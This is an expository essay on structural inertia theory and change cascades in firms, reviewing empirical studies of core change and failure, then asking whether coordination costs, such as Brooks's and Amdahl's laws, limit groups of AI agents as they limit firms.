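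Hannan and colleagues write that the top unit of a chain is more central than the top unit of a star, but under their formula it is less central whenever *p* is below 1. The chain has the higher average centrality if the first change is equally likely to begin in any unit, because a change that begins in B can cascade in the chain but not in the star. The averages are 0.33 for the star, 0.42 for the chain and 0.58 for the chain with the extra link. Hannan and colleagues call this average the organization's intricacy.

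The months in the table are also total working time across units, not calendar time. If B and C both have to change in the star, they can change at the same time and finish in three months, for a total of six months of work. In the chain, C has to wait for B, so the same work takes six calendar months.

The effects look minor with only three units, but they grow quickly with size if *p* is high. Suppose a head office has five divisions, each with five departments, each with five teams. If *p* is 0.5, a change at head office forces about 24 further changes on average. If *p* is 0.1, it forces fewer than one. Making the units five times less likely to disturb one another therefore cuts the expected number of forced changes by a factor of about 28. An organization that wanted to change itself often would do well to reduce *p* first.

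### From a cascade to a failed firm

In this account, a long reorganization is dangerous because it takes attention away from the work that brings in money. When Hewlett-Packard was about to spin off its Agilent business, its chief executive warned the units involved to "keep the plane flying", a reference to early pilots who became so absorbed in a warning light that they forgot to fly the aircraft.

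Hannan and colleagues turn this into three assumptions: a unit misses more opportunities while it is reorganizing, a firm that misses more opportunities gains resources more slowly, and a firm with fewer resources has a higher hazard of failure. So a change raises the hazard most in firms that have high intricacy and take a long time over each repair. The 1984 paper assumed that the hazard rises as a reorganization goes on, whereas Hannan and colleagues derive this from more basic assumptions. Only data can show whether real firms fail because they change their core, but Hannan and colleagues judged that the studies up to 2003 generally supported the theory.

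The model also makes some drastic simplifications, such as giving every pair of connected units in a firm the same *p* and every repair the same expected length. Hannan and colleagues present these as temporary conveniences, not as claims about real firms. They also limit the model to structural causes of delay, leaving out identity, internal politics and learning.

A more serious limitation for anyone interested in self-improvement is that the model includes the costs of a change but not its benefits. General Motors went through a large cascade of changes and came to dominate its industry. Hannan and colleagues suggest that it succeeded despite the disruption because its main competitors were struggling with reorganizations of their own, and Sloan did credit the mistakes of rivals, including Henry Ford. But the new structure may also just have been worth more than it cost. Because the model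 leaves out benefits, we can't use it to distinguish between these explanations. We also can't use it to decide whether a firm should accept a year of disruption to become permanently better at research, a trade-off that a firm with compounding improvements would have to make repeatedly.

### Cascades that managers can't see

In later work, the same three theorists argued that sensible managers undertake dangerous reorganizations because they often can't see how the units below them are connected. They called this opacity. Suppose that, in the chain, A's managers know that A constrains B but not that B constrains C. They expect an average of 0.5 forced changes and 1.5 months of work. The true averages are 0.75 changes and 2.25 months, so they underestimate the job by a third even if their arithmetic is correct.

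The real gap is probably wider, because an unforeseen change usually takes longer to deal with than one people have planned for. Units that know what is coming can all prepare at the same time, instead of finding out one after another, often halfway through some other adjustment.

The theorists' example is Xerox in 1999. The company was doing well when it merged 36 billing centres into three and, at the same time, reassigned its 15,000 sales staff from territories to industries. Billing errors multiplied. Sales staff spent their time correcting them instead of learning their new jobs and meeting their new customers, and many customers left. The chief executive was out within eighteen months. Xerox might have managed either reorganization alone, but errors in one created work in the other. Xerox also faced stronger competition in those months, so the reorganizations may not have caused all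 of its problems.

Culture can also lengthen a cascade. Some organizations have strong unwritten views about which arrangements are acceptable, and people there resist changes that violate those views, even sensible ones. Theorists call this kind of restrictiveness asperity. When Gilbert Amelio tried to centralize Apple in 1997, he faced a culture that prized the freedom to act alone.

Opacity helps explain how inertia could spread through an industry. If it leads managers to systematically underestimate the cost of change, some will start reorganizations that aren't worth it, and their firms will fail more often than firms that don't reorganize. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) derive that median inertia rises over time in a closed population, which no new firms enter. Selection for inertia is stronger among intricate and opaque firms, and weaker among firms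 with restrictive cultures.

Selection can make an industry more inert even if no individual firm becomes more inert. Suppose an industry begins with fifty restless firms and fifty inert ones, and each year 20% of the restless firms and 10% of the inert ones fail. After five years, about sixteen restless firms and thirty inert ones remain, so the inert share has risen from half to nearly two-thirds.

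Real industries rarely meet the condition that no new firms enter. Newcomers may arrive with new designs and few settled habits, as Apple did when it beat IBM to the personal computer. An industry can then keep changing as new firms replace old ones, even if each firm stays much the same.

### Which assumptions are about people?

The 1984 argument depends heavily on human habits and preferences. The cascade model depends on them much less, and several of its assumptions could describe a large computer program as easily as a company.

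These assumptions concern people:

- **Outsiders reward reliability and accountability.** Customers, courts and investors do this, and they may demand the same of an AI developer. A program that rewrites itself in private has no such audience.
- **Structures last because of habit and shared belief.** A program lasts because someone saved the file, and making exact copies of a file doesn't make it any harder to edit. The step from "easy to reproduce" to "hard to change" therefore fails for ordinary code.
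- **Members defend their jobs, status and values.** This accounts for much of the resistance to changing a mission or a form of authority, and for all of the resistance that comes from culture.

These would hold for any system of interdependent parts:

- **A change in one part can force changes in others.** The formula for centrality needs only a set of parts, the links between them and a value for *p*.
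- **Whoever starts a change may not see every link.** Hidden connections and forgotten rules can catch out a programmer, or an AI agent, as well as a manager.
- **Selection favours resistance to change when changes do more harm than good on average.** This requires a population whose members can fail, so it could apply to competing AI systems but not to a single system with no rivals.

The remaining assumptions depend on how the system is built:

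- **Each repair takes a long time.** Three months is reasonable for a department that has to hold meetings and retrain staff. The model works just as well with three minutes, and the total cost falls in proportion.
- **Repairs interrupt useful work.** A firm has only one sales force, which can't reorganize and sell at full strength at the same time. A system that can modify a copy of itself while the original keeps working avoids most of this loss.
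- **Going back is hard.** Xerox could not restore its old customer relationships by reissuing the old organization chart. A system with reliable rollback can end a bad cascade by returning to the last version that worked, provided that something detects the fault and that the damage hasn't spread beyond the system.

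## Does changing its core make a firm more likely to die?

Researchers have used records of real firms to test the structural inertia theory's prediction that changing a core feature raises a firm's risk of failure.

The 60–70% failure rate that managers often hear for change programmes refers to programmes that fall short of their goals, and a firm can survive many of those. *Clinical Organizational Science* reports that researchers have questioned how well the figure was measured.

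### Resetting the clock

Hannan and Freeman argued that a core change puts an old firm back in a position like a new one's. If so, its risk of failure should jump back towards that of a new firm, then fall again as the new arrangements settle. Researchers call this pattern "resetting the clock".

A change may be worth making even if it causes a jump in risk, since the new arrangements may be better than the old ones. In 1995 the organization theorists William Barnett and Glenn Carroll separated the two effects. The process effect is the disruption that comes from changing at all, whatever the firm changes into. The content effect is the difference between the old state and the new one. If a weekly newspaper becomes a daily, the process effect includes the deadlines it misses while reporters and printers get used to the new schedule. The content effect depends on whether dailies in that town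 survive better than weeklies.

An invented example shows how the effects combine. Suppose an established firm has a 4% chance of failing each year if it leaves its core alone. Changing the core would eventually cut this to 2%, but the disruption would add ten percentage points in the first year, and this added risk would halve each year after that.

| Year after the change | Risk that year without the change | Risk that year with the change | Firms still alive without the change | Firms still alive with the change |
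|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 12% | 96% | 88% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 4% | 4.5% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 | 4% | 3.3% | 85% | 76% |
| 5 | 4% | 2.6% | 82% | 74% |
| 10 | 4% | 2.0% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| 11 | 4% | 2.0% | 63.8% | 64.8% |

From the fourth year after a change, a firm that changed is less likely to die than one that didn't. But so many of the firms that changed die early that the share still surviving doesn't catch up with that of the unchanged firms until the eleventh year. A study that followed these firms for only three years would therefore make change look dangerous, while one limited to firms four or more years past a change would make it look beneficial, because it would leave out the early deaths.

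Repeating the change lowers a firm's chance of survival further. Suppose a firm makes a change like this every three years, and each one halves its long-run risk again, from 2% to 1% and then to 0.5%. After nine years, 52% of such firms would be alive, against 69% of firms that never changed. Each firm starts the next change before it has benefited much from the last, so the risk of failure could keep improvements from compounding even in firms that are good at finding them.

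Hannan and Freeman were more pessimistic. They thought that when the future is very uncertain, managers can't tell which changes will turn out well, so the value of a change is close to random. If so, the content effects roughly cancel out across firms, leaving the disruption as the average effect. The outcome therefore depends a lot on how well a firm can judge a change before making it.

### Newspapers, airlines and lenders

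Records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years support the prediction. A newspaper's risk of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined with time. The size of the effect depended on when in its life the newspaper changed.

Kelly and Amburgey, who also worked on the newspaper study, found no such effect among American airlines in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (1991). They followed 136 airlines between 1962 and 1985, of which 62 failed. They counted an airline as changing its core if it switched between carrying one kind of load (passengers, mail, parcels or freight) and carrying several, or if it moved into other lines of business or sold them off. None of these changes had a statistically detectable effect on failure. Only size clearly did, with large airlines failing less often.

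Airlines looked like a good place to find inertia because their customers care a lot about reliability. Eastern Airlines, for example, guaranteed every shuttle passenger a seat, and in 1961 it put on an extra aircraft for one person. The industry also changed suddenly in October 1978, when the US government stopped controlling prices and entry. After that, airlines became less likely to move into or out of other businesses, perhaps because they wanted to spend their money on flying.

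But the study could easily have missed a real danger. The airlines made only 89 core changes, and just ten involved selling off a whole class of subsidiaries. The estimate for that kind of change fits anything from a moderate fall in risk to a several-fold rise. The study also left out some of the big changes that followed deregulation, such as the move from linear routes to hubs.

The theory has more difficulty explaining why Kelly and Amburgey saw no sign that young airlines failed more often than old ones, although they lacked data on the earliest foundings. Data on listed companies also suggest that young firms aren't at greater risk. If a firm's risk of failure doesn't fall with age, changing its core can't raise that risk by making it like a new firm again, though the change might still be disruptive.

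Earlier tests had mixed results. In a study of voluntary organizations that Kelly and Amburgey summarize, changing the service area or the sponsor was associated with a higher risk of failure, but changing the goals or the structure was not. The result for goals fits poorly with Hannan and Freeman's view that goals are the feature with the strongest constraints on change. In an early version of a study published in 1992, Heather Haveman examined eight core changes by California savings and loan associations, which take deposits and lend mainly to home buyers. Three raised the risk of failure, and the other five had no detectable effect.

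The results stayed mixed as studies accumulated. *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002) cites research that found short-term harm among American bicycle makers and among women's and racial minority organizations, but also two studies of the wine industry and one of American carmakers that found the opposite.

### Carmakers and the size of the firm

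The disagreement may arise partly because the same change is dangerous for some firms and harmless for others. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll tested this in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (2003), using all the American carmakers they could find between 1885 and 1981, 2,197 in total. For each year they took the range of engine power across a firm's models, and they recorded a change whenever the midpoint of that range moved. They counted a firm as failed if it closed or left for another industry, but not if it merged.

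On average, these shifts had no significant effect on failure, but the effect varied widely with firm size. For a firm that sold cars with only one engine size and made one car a year, a shift was associated with a hazard of failure about 28% lower than without one. The relative hazard peaked at 2,600 cars a year, where a shift was associated with a hazard 1.7 times as high. Above roughly a million cars a year, a shift no longer raised the hazard.

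Dobrev and colleagues attribute the rise to the amount of reorganizing that a bigger factory has to do, and the fall among the largest firms to the resources that companies such as Ford could draw on. Hannan and Freeman had expected the smallest firms to suffer most. Though a workshop that builds a few cars by hand may have few resources, it also has very little to reorganize.

A broad range of models also reduced the added risk, probably because a firm with many different models already knows how to move people and equipment between them. The 1.7 fell to about 1.5 for a firm with a range of average width, and a range of 67 horsepower or more canceled the added risk.

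This study may not be about core change. The carmakers moved their midpoints in more than half of the yearly records, but core change is supposed to be rare and dangerous. Some of these moves must have been as minor as dropping a slow-selling model.

A firm can also avoid a bad change by learning that its content is bad before reorganizing around it. In the late 1930s Ford tried to reach new customers with a smaller car. After several years of development, the car was 600 pounds lighter than the regular model but would have cost only $36 less to build, so Ford dropped it. Ford lost the money it had spent on development but avoided reorganizing its factories and dealers around a car that made no money.

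In several other studies that Dobrev and colleagues mention, the risk of death did not fall in the years after a change. Disruption should be temporary, so a risk that stays high suggests that some firms moved into a worse position and stayed there. That is a content effect, which practice at reorganizing wouldn't fix.

### Staff who leave

Records of firms' births, changes and deaths don't show what goes wrong inside a firm between those events. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) examines one possibility, that people leave, using yearly data from 1991 to 1995 on more than a hundred young technology firms in Silicon Valley.

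The researchers asked each founder what model of an organization they had in mind when they started the firm, and asked the current chief executive what the model was now. They sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm (affection for it, interesting work or money), how the firm would control their work, and how it would choose them. For example, a firm had changed its model if it once hired people for their fit with its culture and now hired them for the skills the next task needed.

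Firms that changed their model lost more staff, and the departures seemed to be concentrated among the most senior employees. Higher turnover was in turn associated with worse revenue growth. This supports the idea that core change disrupts a firm by breaking an understanding with the people who joined under the old model. In a start-up, those people may hold much of the firm's knowledge.

This evidence concerns slower growth rather than death, however, and the sample could hardly have included the worst cases. In the first round, the researchers wrote to 250 firms. Some had already closed, moved or been bought, and 109 agreed to take part. If a change of model had killed a firm before the researchers arrived, they could not have interviewed its founder. The true damage could therefore be greater than the study measured. This kind of damage requires workers who can resent a change and take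 their knowledge elsewhere.

### Failing firms change because they are failing

Most of these studies compare firms that changed with firms that didn't, and Beck and colleagues think this is a serious mistake. Firms don't change at random. For example, a successful firm might rent more space, and a struggling one might replace its boss. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the change with the effects of whatever led to it.

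Suppose firm A grows by 10% a year and firm B by 2%. After five years A moves to bigger premises, and the disruption cuts its growth to 7% for the next five. B never moves. Growth averages 7% in the years after a move and 4.7% in all the other years (five of A's and ten of B's). Comparing these averages makes the move appear to add more than two points to growth, even though it cut A's growth by three.

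A fixed-effects model avoids this problem by comparing each firm with itself before and after the change. Beck and colleagues tried both methods on about 1,370 firms founded around Munich in 1985 and 1986. The table gives the estimated effects of five changes on yearly workforce growth, in approximate percentage points.

| Change | Comparing different firms | Comparing each firm with itself |
|---|---|---|
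| More space | +10 | −2 |
| New location | +5 | −2 |
| More equity | +8 | −1 |
| New legal form | +6 | 0 |
| New chief executive | 0 | −11 |

With the usual method, four of the changes appear to help and replacing the chief executive makes no difference. With the corrected method, the four have no detectable effect and replacing the chief executive does a lot of harm. Beck and colleagues class the four as peripheral changes and replacing the chief executive as a core change, so the corrected results are what Hannan and Freeman would predict.

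I wouldn't put too much weight on that agreement. The study of voluntary organizations classed a new chief executive as a peripheral change and found that it was associated with a lower risk of failure. If researchers can choose whether to call a change core or peripheral, the theory can fit either result. Also, 96% of the Munich firms had fewer than ten workers, so replacing the chief executive often meant replacing a large part of the firm.

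The method removes lasting differences between firms, but not changes in a firm's fortunes over time. If a firm began to decline in its third year and replaced its boss in the fourth, its growth would be lower after the replacement even if the new boss did nothing wrong. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits short periods in which each firm's underlying performance is fairly stable.

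Even this remedy is unavailable for survival, because a firm dies only once and nobody can compare its failures before and after a change. When researchers applied standard survival models to the Munich firms, all five changes appeared to protect them, including a new chief executive. Beck and colleagues think this is very probably an illusion, and the studies of newspapers, airlines and carmakers are open to the same bias. It can make change look safer than it is if healthy firms do most of the changing, or more dangerous if struggling firms do.

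Unfinished changes are another source of error. A carmaker that runs out of money while retooling for a new engine never sells the new model, so Dobrev and colleagues would have counted it as a firm that died without changing. Their count of changes may therefore leave out the most disruptive ones.

### Does practice make change safer?

In the invented example, every change was equally disruptive. If a firm got better at changing, later changes would disrupt it less and it could safely make them more often, which would be close to recursive self-improvement.

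Some evidence suggests that experience with change may make further change less dangerous. Among the carmakers, each earlier shift went with a hazard about 3% lower. Kelly and Amburgey found no accumulating danger among airlines, and suggested that the airlines might have developed routines for handling change. But a firm has to live a long time to make many shifts, so a long history of change is partly a sign of a robust firm. The carmaker study adjusted for years in the industry, but put everything beyond seven years into a single group, so it could not fully separate the effect of experience with change from the robustness of long-lived firms.

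Firms also seem to repeat past changes. Airlines that had made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again. A carmaker with 17 past shifts was about twice as likely to shift as one with none, and more than four times as likely in years when the market leaders' range had not moved. Dobrev and colleagues read this as habit overriding judgement. A firm that changes out of habit isn't necessarily getting better at changing.

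Beck and colleagues doubt that firms develop a habit of changing. Some firms are prone to change from the start and others never change. Firms with no past changes include both kinds, but those with five are all prone to change. The chance of another change then appears to rise with every change, even if each firm's own chance stays the same.

They tested this on 246 personnel rules at a German bank, 79 quality rules at a manufacturer, and Viennese newspapers between the world wars, with separate tests for changes in how often the newspapers appeared and changes in who printed them. In all four tests, when they compared each rule or newspaper only with itself over time, the more often it had changed, the less likely it was to change again. They concluded that a good revision leaves less to fix, so the next one is less urgent. On that reading, self-modification tends to slow down rather than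 accelerate.

This result may be a statistical artefact too. If a rule changed exactly once in the records, that change came when its count of past changes was zero, and none came after the count reached one. Comparing such a rule with itself will always make it look as if the first change prevented a second. We can't tell from these data whether organizations that change often are learning, stuck in a habit, or just different from the others.

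### A risk that depends on the circumstances

Some core changes seem to endanger some firms, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that changing its core makes a firm more likely to die. Among carmakers, mid-sized firms with a narrow range were most at risk. Among voluntary organizations, a new sponsor was a worse sign for survival than a new goal.

The same change can help a firm in one environment and harm it in another. A broad range of engines lowered a carmaker's risk of failure while many firms shared the market, but raised it once the four largest firms had taken most of the sales. If a manager had learned from the industry's early decades that broadening the range helps a firm survive, that lesson would later have become false.

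Whether improvements can compound depends more on how much disruption each change causes than on whether it causes any. In the invented example, a change added ten percentage points to the first year's risk, and firms that repeated it every three years died faster than firms that never changed. If the same change added only two points, the first year's risk would be 4%, the same as before the change, and the risk after that would be lower. A firm could then make the change every year without ever facing more risk than if it had never changed.

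## Do coordination costs limit groups of AI agents as they limit firms?

Even a firm that could change its core safely would have to coordinate its people, which takes more of everyone's time as the firm grows. Fred Brooks saw this in the 1960s while managing development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) introduced Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from people who were busy working on it, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

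Brooks counted a channel of communication for every pair of people who might need to talk. A team of *n* people has this many:

channels = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten people can form 45 pairs and fifty can form 1,225, so a team five times as big has about 27 times as many possible communication channels. This is the worst case, since few people need to talk to all their colleagues.

A hierarchy needs far fewer channels. If each person in a fifty-person firm communicates only with their manager and direct reports, there are 49. But messages then take longer and lose detail on the way. Suppose an engineer's note has to pass through three managers to reach an engineer in another division. If each manager takes a day and leaves out a tenth of what they received, the note arrives three days late with about 73% of its content.

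The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy used costs like these in 1992 to explain how far people specialize. They argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often matters more than the size of the market, which Adam Smith had thought set the limit. In their model, people in a larger team each produce more because they can concentrate on narrower tasks, but coordination also costs more per person. A team is at its best size when one more member would add as much to the cost as to the benefit.

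Suppose each member of a team of *n* people produces 10√*n* units and loses *n* units to coordination. Net output per person is highest in a team of 25, at 25 units. If coordination losses halve, the best size rises to 100 and net output to 50 units per person. Reducing coordination losses therefore raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Becker and Murphy also thought that growing knowledge makes specialization more valuable. If better knowledge doubles what each person produces, to 20√*n*, and coordination losses stay at *n*, the best size is again 100, but each person nets 100 units. Coordination costs can thus limit the size of a team at any given time without stopping growth.

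In 2000 another economist, Luis Garicano, explained why firms put experts above other workers. Training everyone to solve every problem would be wasteful, so workers learn to handle the common problems and pass only the hard ones upward. If each worker passes on one problem a day, and explaining it to a manager and solving it takes half an hour, a manager with an eight-hour day can support 16 workers. If it took five minutes, the manager could support 96.

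### What copying removes

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI would eliminate most of these costs. In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines a company staffed and managed entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a person can. He gave a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Copying would remove most of the cost of hiring and training. Once a company had one excellent AI engineer, it could run thousands of copies with the same skills and judgement, or copy a whole team that had worked well together. A new copy would still have to catch up on a project, because recent decisions are in files and messages, not in its weights. The company could avoid this by copying an agent partway through a job, along with everything it had read so far. Running more agents brings other costs, however. *Reliable agent engineering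 should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares an increase in the number of agents to the growth of a firm, with economies and diseconomies of scale, and counts maintenance among the costs.

Garicano's reason for having a hierarchy would change too. Every copy could have the expert's knowledge, so the expense of training would no longer be a reason to pass problems upward. Agents might still do so because large models cost more to run than small ones. Patel points to an existing technique, speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. This resembles Garicano's arrangement, except that the scarce resource is computing power rather than an expert's time.

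Some knowledge in a firm is hard to pass on. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge needed is local, changes quickly, and is hard to put into words. A shopkeeper, for example, may know which customers will accept a substitute when an item runs out, without having written it down. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) say they think powerful AI weakens Hayek's argument by turning local knowledge into data and model weights that a firm can send anywhere, and by letting the centre process far more information than a human planner could. Their example is Walmart, whose headquarters analyses detailed sales data from its shops.

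They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Let λ be how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters controls both cafés instead of one. Let α be the share of that effort's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more if:

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), central ownership is better when joint control makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. This assumes that local knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, ownership of the cafés by their local managers is always better in the model.

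So AI could make larger organizations workable, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict. Research is a harder case than running cafés because much of the knowledge that matters doesn't exist yet. Copying can spread an experiment's result immediately, but only after the experiment has finished.

People in firms may also withhold or distort information because their interests differ. Copying an agent doesn't remove such conflicts when the copies work for different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents have separate principals (the people they act for), private information or isolated workspaces. Copies that all work for one owner might avoid these conflicts if they share the owner's goals.

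### Can copies communicate without loss?

Patel's boldest claim is that copies of an AI would have "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." He expects them to exchange latent representations instead of words. These are the lists of numbers that a neural network passes between its layers. Identical copies use them in the same way, so they wouldn't need to turn thoughts into language and back, which can lose meaning.

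Most experiments so far use agents that write to one another in ordinary language, so they can't show how well latent communication would work. They do show that running the same model isn't enough for two agents to understand each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. Each worked in its own copy of the code and saw only its own instructions, but could message its partner at any time. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messaging reduced clashing edits but didn't raise the pairs' success rate.

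A better channel would probably prevent some of these failures, such as vague messages, repetition and ignored questions. But agents also sent warnings too late to affect a decision, and broke promises about what they would write. Even a clear message is of little use if the recipient has already finished the code or doesn't act on it. The researchers chose features that needed changes to overlapping code, so the result is weak evidence about jobs that can be split into separate parts.

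Reading also takes computing power, however clear the messages are. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the cost of a debate in which *K* agents answer a question over *T* rounds and, after the first round, read everyone else's latest answer. The total, expressed as the number of separate answers that one agent could have produced for the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads or writes), is:

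cost = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary question and answer. If *r* is one half, a two-round debate between five agents uses as many tokens as answering the question 20 separate times. With fifty agents, the equivalent is 1,325 times, of which 1,225 come from agents reading one another's answers. Latent messages might take less compute to read, but the total would still grow roughly with the square of the group's size if every agent read every other agent's messages. AI groups therefore have the same reason as firms to send messages through a centre.

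Lossless communication is also least useful between truly identical copies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if agents all have the same evidence, exchanging messages can't add information about the right answer, though discussion could still help by making them think for longer. Copies can inform each other only after they have seen different things, and then the recipient has to work out what matters. In an experiment that split the evidence among agents running an open-weight model, the agents scored below random guessing among four options, even after debating.

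Patel raises a related doubt in a footnote. AI firms might want to keep communicating through a limited set of symbols, because doing so forces the sender to compress what it knows into something useful. Faster and fuller communication would make many kinds of misunderstanding rarer, but a group of agents would still have to decide what each member needs to know.

### Tasks that depend on one another

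The parts of a program have the same kind of links that spread a cascade through a firm. Copying workers doesn't remove these links, but redesigning the program into parts that rarely affect each other can.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested how much trouble links between agents cause by giving teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When agents chose their own subtasks, the median team was only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent, and the median number of failed tests along the way rose from 4 to 19.

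The self-organizing agents shared a workspace, but they still edited the same files at the same time, rewrote each other's finished work, and began subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. Shared memory lets every agent see the latest version, but it doesn't determine who may change it. Assigning the work in advance did, but it also meant longer waits for the slowest agent.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications with the Kimi K2 model. The total number of tokens rose with team size, so a single agent did the job with the fewest tokens. Tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight members, then rose. They call eight the efficient size, but dividing a fixed job among more agents should reduce each one's share even if the team is wasteful. The rise beyond eight is more informative,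 because it means the total grew faster than the team did.

They also tried Brooks's remedy for programming teams, the "surgical team", in which a few specialists work around a central coordinator. It matched other ways of organizing agents on quality and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer. Hierarchy slowed the agents, as it does firms, even without human managers.

### Work that has to be done in sequence

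Some steps can't begin until others have finished. Nobody can analyse the results of an experiment before running it, for example, and a thousand perfectly coordinated copies would have to wait just as one would. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the greatest possible speed-up from dividing a job among *n* workers when a share *s* of the work is sequential:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

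| Number of agents | 50% sequential | 10% sequential | 1% sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 | 100 |

If 10% of a job must be done sequentially, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one agent, and 1,000 agents finish it only 9.9 times as fast. Reducing the sequential share to 1% would help far more than adding another million agents.

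These figures assume that coordination takes no time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a factor for how efficiently a system organizes its agents, which keeps the speed-up below Amdahl's figure. With this factor, adding agents never slows a job down, though the gain may become too small to justify them. Another extension, Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, does allow for a slowdown, because it includes the time spent keeping workers consistent with each other.

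Suppose one agent would need 1,000 hours for a job that is 10% sequential, and each additional agent adds six minutes of coordination to the whole job. The fastest team has about 95 agents and finishes in 119 hours. With 1,000 agents the job takes 201 hours, because coordination takes up about 100 of them. Cutting the six minutes to six seconds would cut the time for 1,000 agents to about 103 hours. Faster communication can therefore bring a large team close to Amdahl's limit, the 100 hours of sequential work, but not below it.

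Mieczkowski and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they assigned the teams' work in advance. Speed-ups were largest when eighteen of the twenty subtasks were independent, and almost absent when sixteen depended on one another. On those mostly sequential jobs, teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. On the mostly independent jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of Amdahl's limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear shortfall, so some of the loss comes from particular models rather than from teamwork itself.

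### When groups beat single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The models came from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. Some groups had a coordinator, some debated as equals, some did both, and in others the agents worked separately before a program joined their outputs. Single agents and groups had the same tools and instructions and matched computing budgets. The table shows the difference between each group's success rate and the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

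| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best group structure | Worst group structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Computer administration | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks and structures, the average change was −0.3%, but results varied enormously. Financial analysis suited groups because one agent could study the news while others read company filings and looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. The game required agents to craft objects in *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the last. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory,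 which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that groups rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is better treated as a rule of thumb. It correctly predicted 15 of 16 further cases, but the statistical term representing it became inconclusive when they accounted for having only six kinds of task. In office work, a group can also do slightly better than a single agent whose success rate is above the threshold.

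Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model that could explain why stronger agents gain less from discussion. Suppose each round of debate corrects 20% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10% of those that are right. If half the agents start with the right answer, 55% have it after one round. If 80% start with it, the share falls to 76%. In both cases, the share moves towards 67%, where the two effects balance. To keep gaining from debate, strong agents would have to get better at resisting bad arguments as well as at finding answers.

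Kim and colleagues report that groups whose agents worked separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. Groups whose agents worked separately failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents. Groups with a coordinator failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

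In the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of steps by about 3.3, while Brooks's formula multiplies the number of channels in a large team by about four. The fit uses averages from a few small groups with different structures, so it is weak evidence about groups of hundreds. Because the groups had matched budgets, every message also left less for the task. A laboratory with computing power to spare might still choose a wasteful group if the group finished the task sooner.

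Misunderstanding between agents is only one reason groups of them fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of seven multi-agent systems and found that their gains on popular tests were often minimal. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting classification as having fourteen kinds of failure, grouped under poor specification, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. An agent working alone can also misread its instructions or fail to check its work, so better models could reduce many of these failures without any new way of communicating.

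### Using one agent instead of a group

Firms need many people because one person can do only a limited amount of work. An AI developer can instead give a single agent a better model or more computing power. In results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, one model gave the right answer 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a vote among five separate answers, with no discussion, reached 74.7%. The same audit covered nine studies, with 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single answer. In 53 of those comparisons, the advantage disappeared once the single model could also produce several answers. Most of the comparisons gave every agent the same question, so they aren't evidence against dividing a large job among agents.

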